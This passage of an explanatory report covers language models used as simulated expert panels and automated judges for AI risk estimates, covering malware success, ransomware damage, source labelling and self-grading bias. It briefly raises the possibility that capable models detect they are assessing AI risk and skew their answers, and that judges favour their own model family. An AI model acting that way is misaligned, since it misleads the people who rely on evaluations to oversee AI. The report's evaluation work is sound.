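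The test of evidence gave clearer support. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the correlation was near zero or negative when the panel saw only anonymous numbers, and rose above 0.85 when it also saw descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. When the models had to recall the Cybench results from memory, their average error was 13 to 19 percentage points, compared with about 5 points when they had the evidence, so they were probably not just repeating figures from their training data.

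To compare panels simulated by language models with human ones, Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier study in which two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed at developing malware with an AI model's help. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them, Panel A, by only 5.0 points, so it must have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6. The Opus panel differed from Panel A by 12.8 points. When human panels disagree this much, a simulated panel can easily come close to one of them, and nobody knows which panel was right.

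### Where simulated experts went wrong

Murray and colleagues got less encouraging results when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and compared its estimates with those of the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were on average within 6% of the humans' estimates, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

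Such gaps multiply, because the total risk is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. If a panel's estimates of three of these quantities are each 55% too low and the fourth is accurate, its total will be about one-eleventh of the correct figure. In the study, the humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

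The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the humans did, and a second round didn't noticeably improve their estimates. They sometimes expected an AI model that could do harder tasks to help attackers less, although the instructions said that it could do all the easier tasks too. The humans also made odd mistakes. One apparently ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate only a third as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

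Lorenz and Fritz found a likely source of some of these errors when they reran the study. According to the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the average among victims who pay, and the human experts started from $550,000. In both the GPT-5.1 panel and the Opus panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, which is 70% lower. A similar misreading might explain part of the gap that Murray and colleagues found, although they used a different model.

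Discussion made the error worse in the Opus panel. The one simulated expert who had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was unusually high. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly explained why the others differed. Clearer wording of the ambiguous question fixed the problem in both panels, but a panel of people would probably have included several who read it correctly, as the original human panel did.

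The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of personas. These are the panels' final median estimates for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks:

| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the humans and 157,500 for Opus. Both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement, so an organiser couldn't have told from their reasons which estimate to trust.

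Personas provide much less variety than their job titles suggest. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five specialist personas with identical "superforecasters", the panels' estimates of malware success moved by only 2 to 3 percentage points. If the errors of five personas had a correlation of 0.9, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts, and adding 95 more personas would hardly raise that number.

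*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports even weaker results from a security survey. Models given the same personas and questions rarely gave similar answers. Their answers also changed between runs and poorly matched those of six human experts. The experts disagreed widely with each other too, so the poor match doesn't prove that the models were wrong. The paper recommends using simulated experts to explore ideas, not to replace individual experts' judgments.

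Some workshop participants had similar doubts, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether simulated experts could work, because human experts are so scarce. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the models that estimate the risk are built in much the same way as the models that pose it. More capable models might also detect that they are helping to assess AI risk and give skewed answers. Policymakers may distrust even accurate simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated experts with human oversight and using several different methods.

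### Automated judges built from expert standards

At Forum AI, Goldfarb and colleagues' company, experts define a standard and a language model applies it. Before joining a panel, candidates work through practice cases, some of them ambiguous, and the company looks at how carefully they reason rather than whether their answers match its own.

The company then interviews senior experts about real AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. It reports several hundred hours of interviews across different fields. Staff turn the recurring reasons into written rules, and a mostly different group of experts uses the rules to label a set of answers. A senior expert settles disagreements, and the resulting "gold" labels become the answer key for the automated judge. Engineers adjust the judge until its labels stop getting closer to the experts' labels, or until it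 agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. They are not allowed to change the rules to suit the judge.

Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts who hadn't written the rules for judging sources labelled about 150 cited sources, and two experts labelled about 160 answers for neutrality. The table compares the experts' agreement with the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels it found, and is at most 1.

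| What they judged | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against expert consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or commercial | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so they don't show that the judge was more reliable than the experts. The judge's 0.97 is also easier to reach than it looks, because few of the outlets were state-controlled. If 5% were, a judge that never flagged any would still score about 0.93. With both categories counted equally, that judge would score only 0.49. Forum AI's judge scored 0.95 on that measure, so it did identify state-controlled outlets.

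Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build their own source judges without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on spotting bad sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' judges. They conclude that expert reasoning is the critical ingredient, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the unguided agents also had to invent their own definition of a good source, saw no gold labels and had only one chance to revise. A fairer test would give an agent the gold labels without the interviews. The team plans to test the contribution of expert input more closely.

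Even the guided judge was much better at labelling single sources than at assessing whole answers, which is what a safety set usually requires. Its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources correlated only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

The paper argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, and the same objection applies to Forum AI, which is describing and testing its own product. The company also hasn't shown that the method works for hazardous content. Deciding whether a state controls a broadcaster is much closer to looking up a fact than is deciding whether an explanation of virology would help an attacker. The senior expert's decisions also hide disagreements, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge. If experts disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, the automated judge would apply the rule the senior expert chose to every answer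 it graded.

### Models that mark their own test

A language model may help to write or mark a test that is later used to evaluate it or a closely related model. The eight models that proposed actions for Wu and colleagues' medical answer key could all have missed the same danger. The models being tested and the program that marks their answers could then miss it too. Forum AI's expert-guided source judge runs on Claude Code, which would be a concern if a customer used the judge to compare Claude with other companies' models.

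*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared language models as judges with 26 professionals from a payment network. The models whose ratings were closest to the professionals' were those that rated their own work more harshly than other models did. The professionals rated only five pieces of writing, so the result only hints that how a model rates its own work matters and can't show how much.

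*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene chatbot, concludes that agreement between several automated judges can't show whether any of them is correct, and that a human expert has to mark some answers too.

An organiser can check whether a judge model favours answers from its own model family. Suppose experts find 100 harmful answers from that family and 100 from another company's model. If the judge passes 16 of the first hundred and 4 of the second, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the organiser should use a different judge. The organiser can also record which model drafted each item, then recalculate that model's score without the items it drafted.

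### Testing a model like any other expert

An organiser should treat a simulated expert like a human one and score it on seed questions before giving it any weight. The answers to these questions must have become available only after the model's training ended, and the model must not be able to search for them. The organiser should score questions about probabilities separately from questions about quantities, because Murray and colleagues' simulated experts did much better on probabilities. The scores no longer apply once the developer updates the model.

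Ten seed questions may not be enough to detect overconfident simulated experts. Suppose the organiser drops any panel whose 90% ranges miss the truth on five or more of the ten. This rule would catch a panel whose ranges contain the truth only 39% of the time in about 85% of cases, but it would catch one whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time in only about 3% of cases. Fatigue doesn't limit how many questions a model can answer, so the organiser can use many more seeds, provided that they don't all depend on the same event.

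The five personas should count as one expert because they all come from the same model. On a panel with six people and equal weights, counting the personas separately would give the model 45% of the total weight, compared with 14% if they counted as one member. The people should give their own estimates before they see the model's, because an estimate that sounds confident could influence them.

A sample of human verdicts can correct the failure rate calculated from an automated judge's harm verdicts, which seed questions can't test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes this kind of correction for studies that use language models to predict people's answers. Suppose a judge marks 2,000 chatbot answers and labels 18% harmful. Experts and the judge then both mark another 200, chosen at random from the same source. The experts label 23% harmful and the judge 17%,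 so the organiser adds the six-point difference to the 18% and reports 24%.

If the experts and the judge disagreed on 20 of the 200 answers, the corrected figure would typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the experts' 200 verdicts alone. Without the judge, the experts would have to mark about 320 answers to be as precise, so the judge saves them about 120 verdicts, or four hours at two minutes each. A judge that agreed with the experts more often would save more time, but the corrected rate would still reflect those experts' standard of harm.
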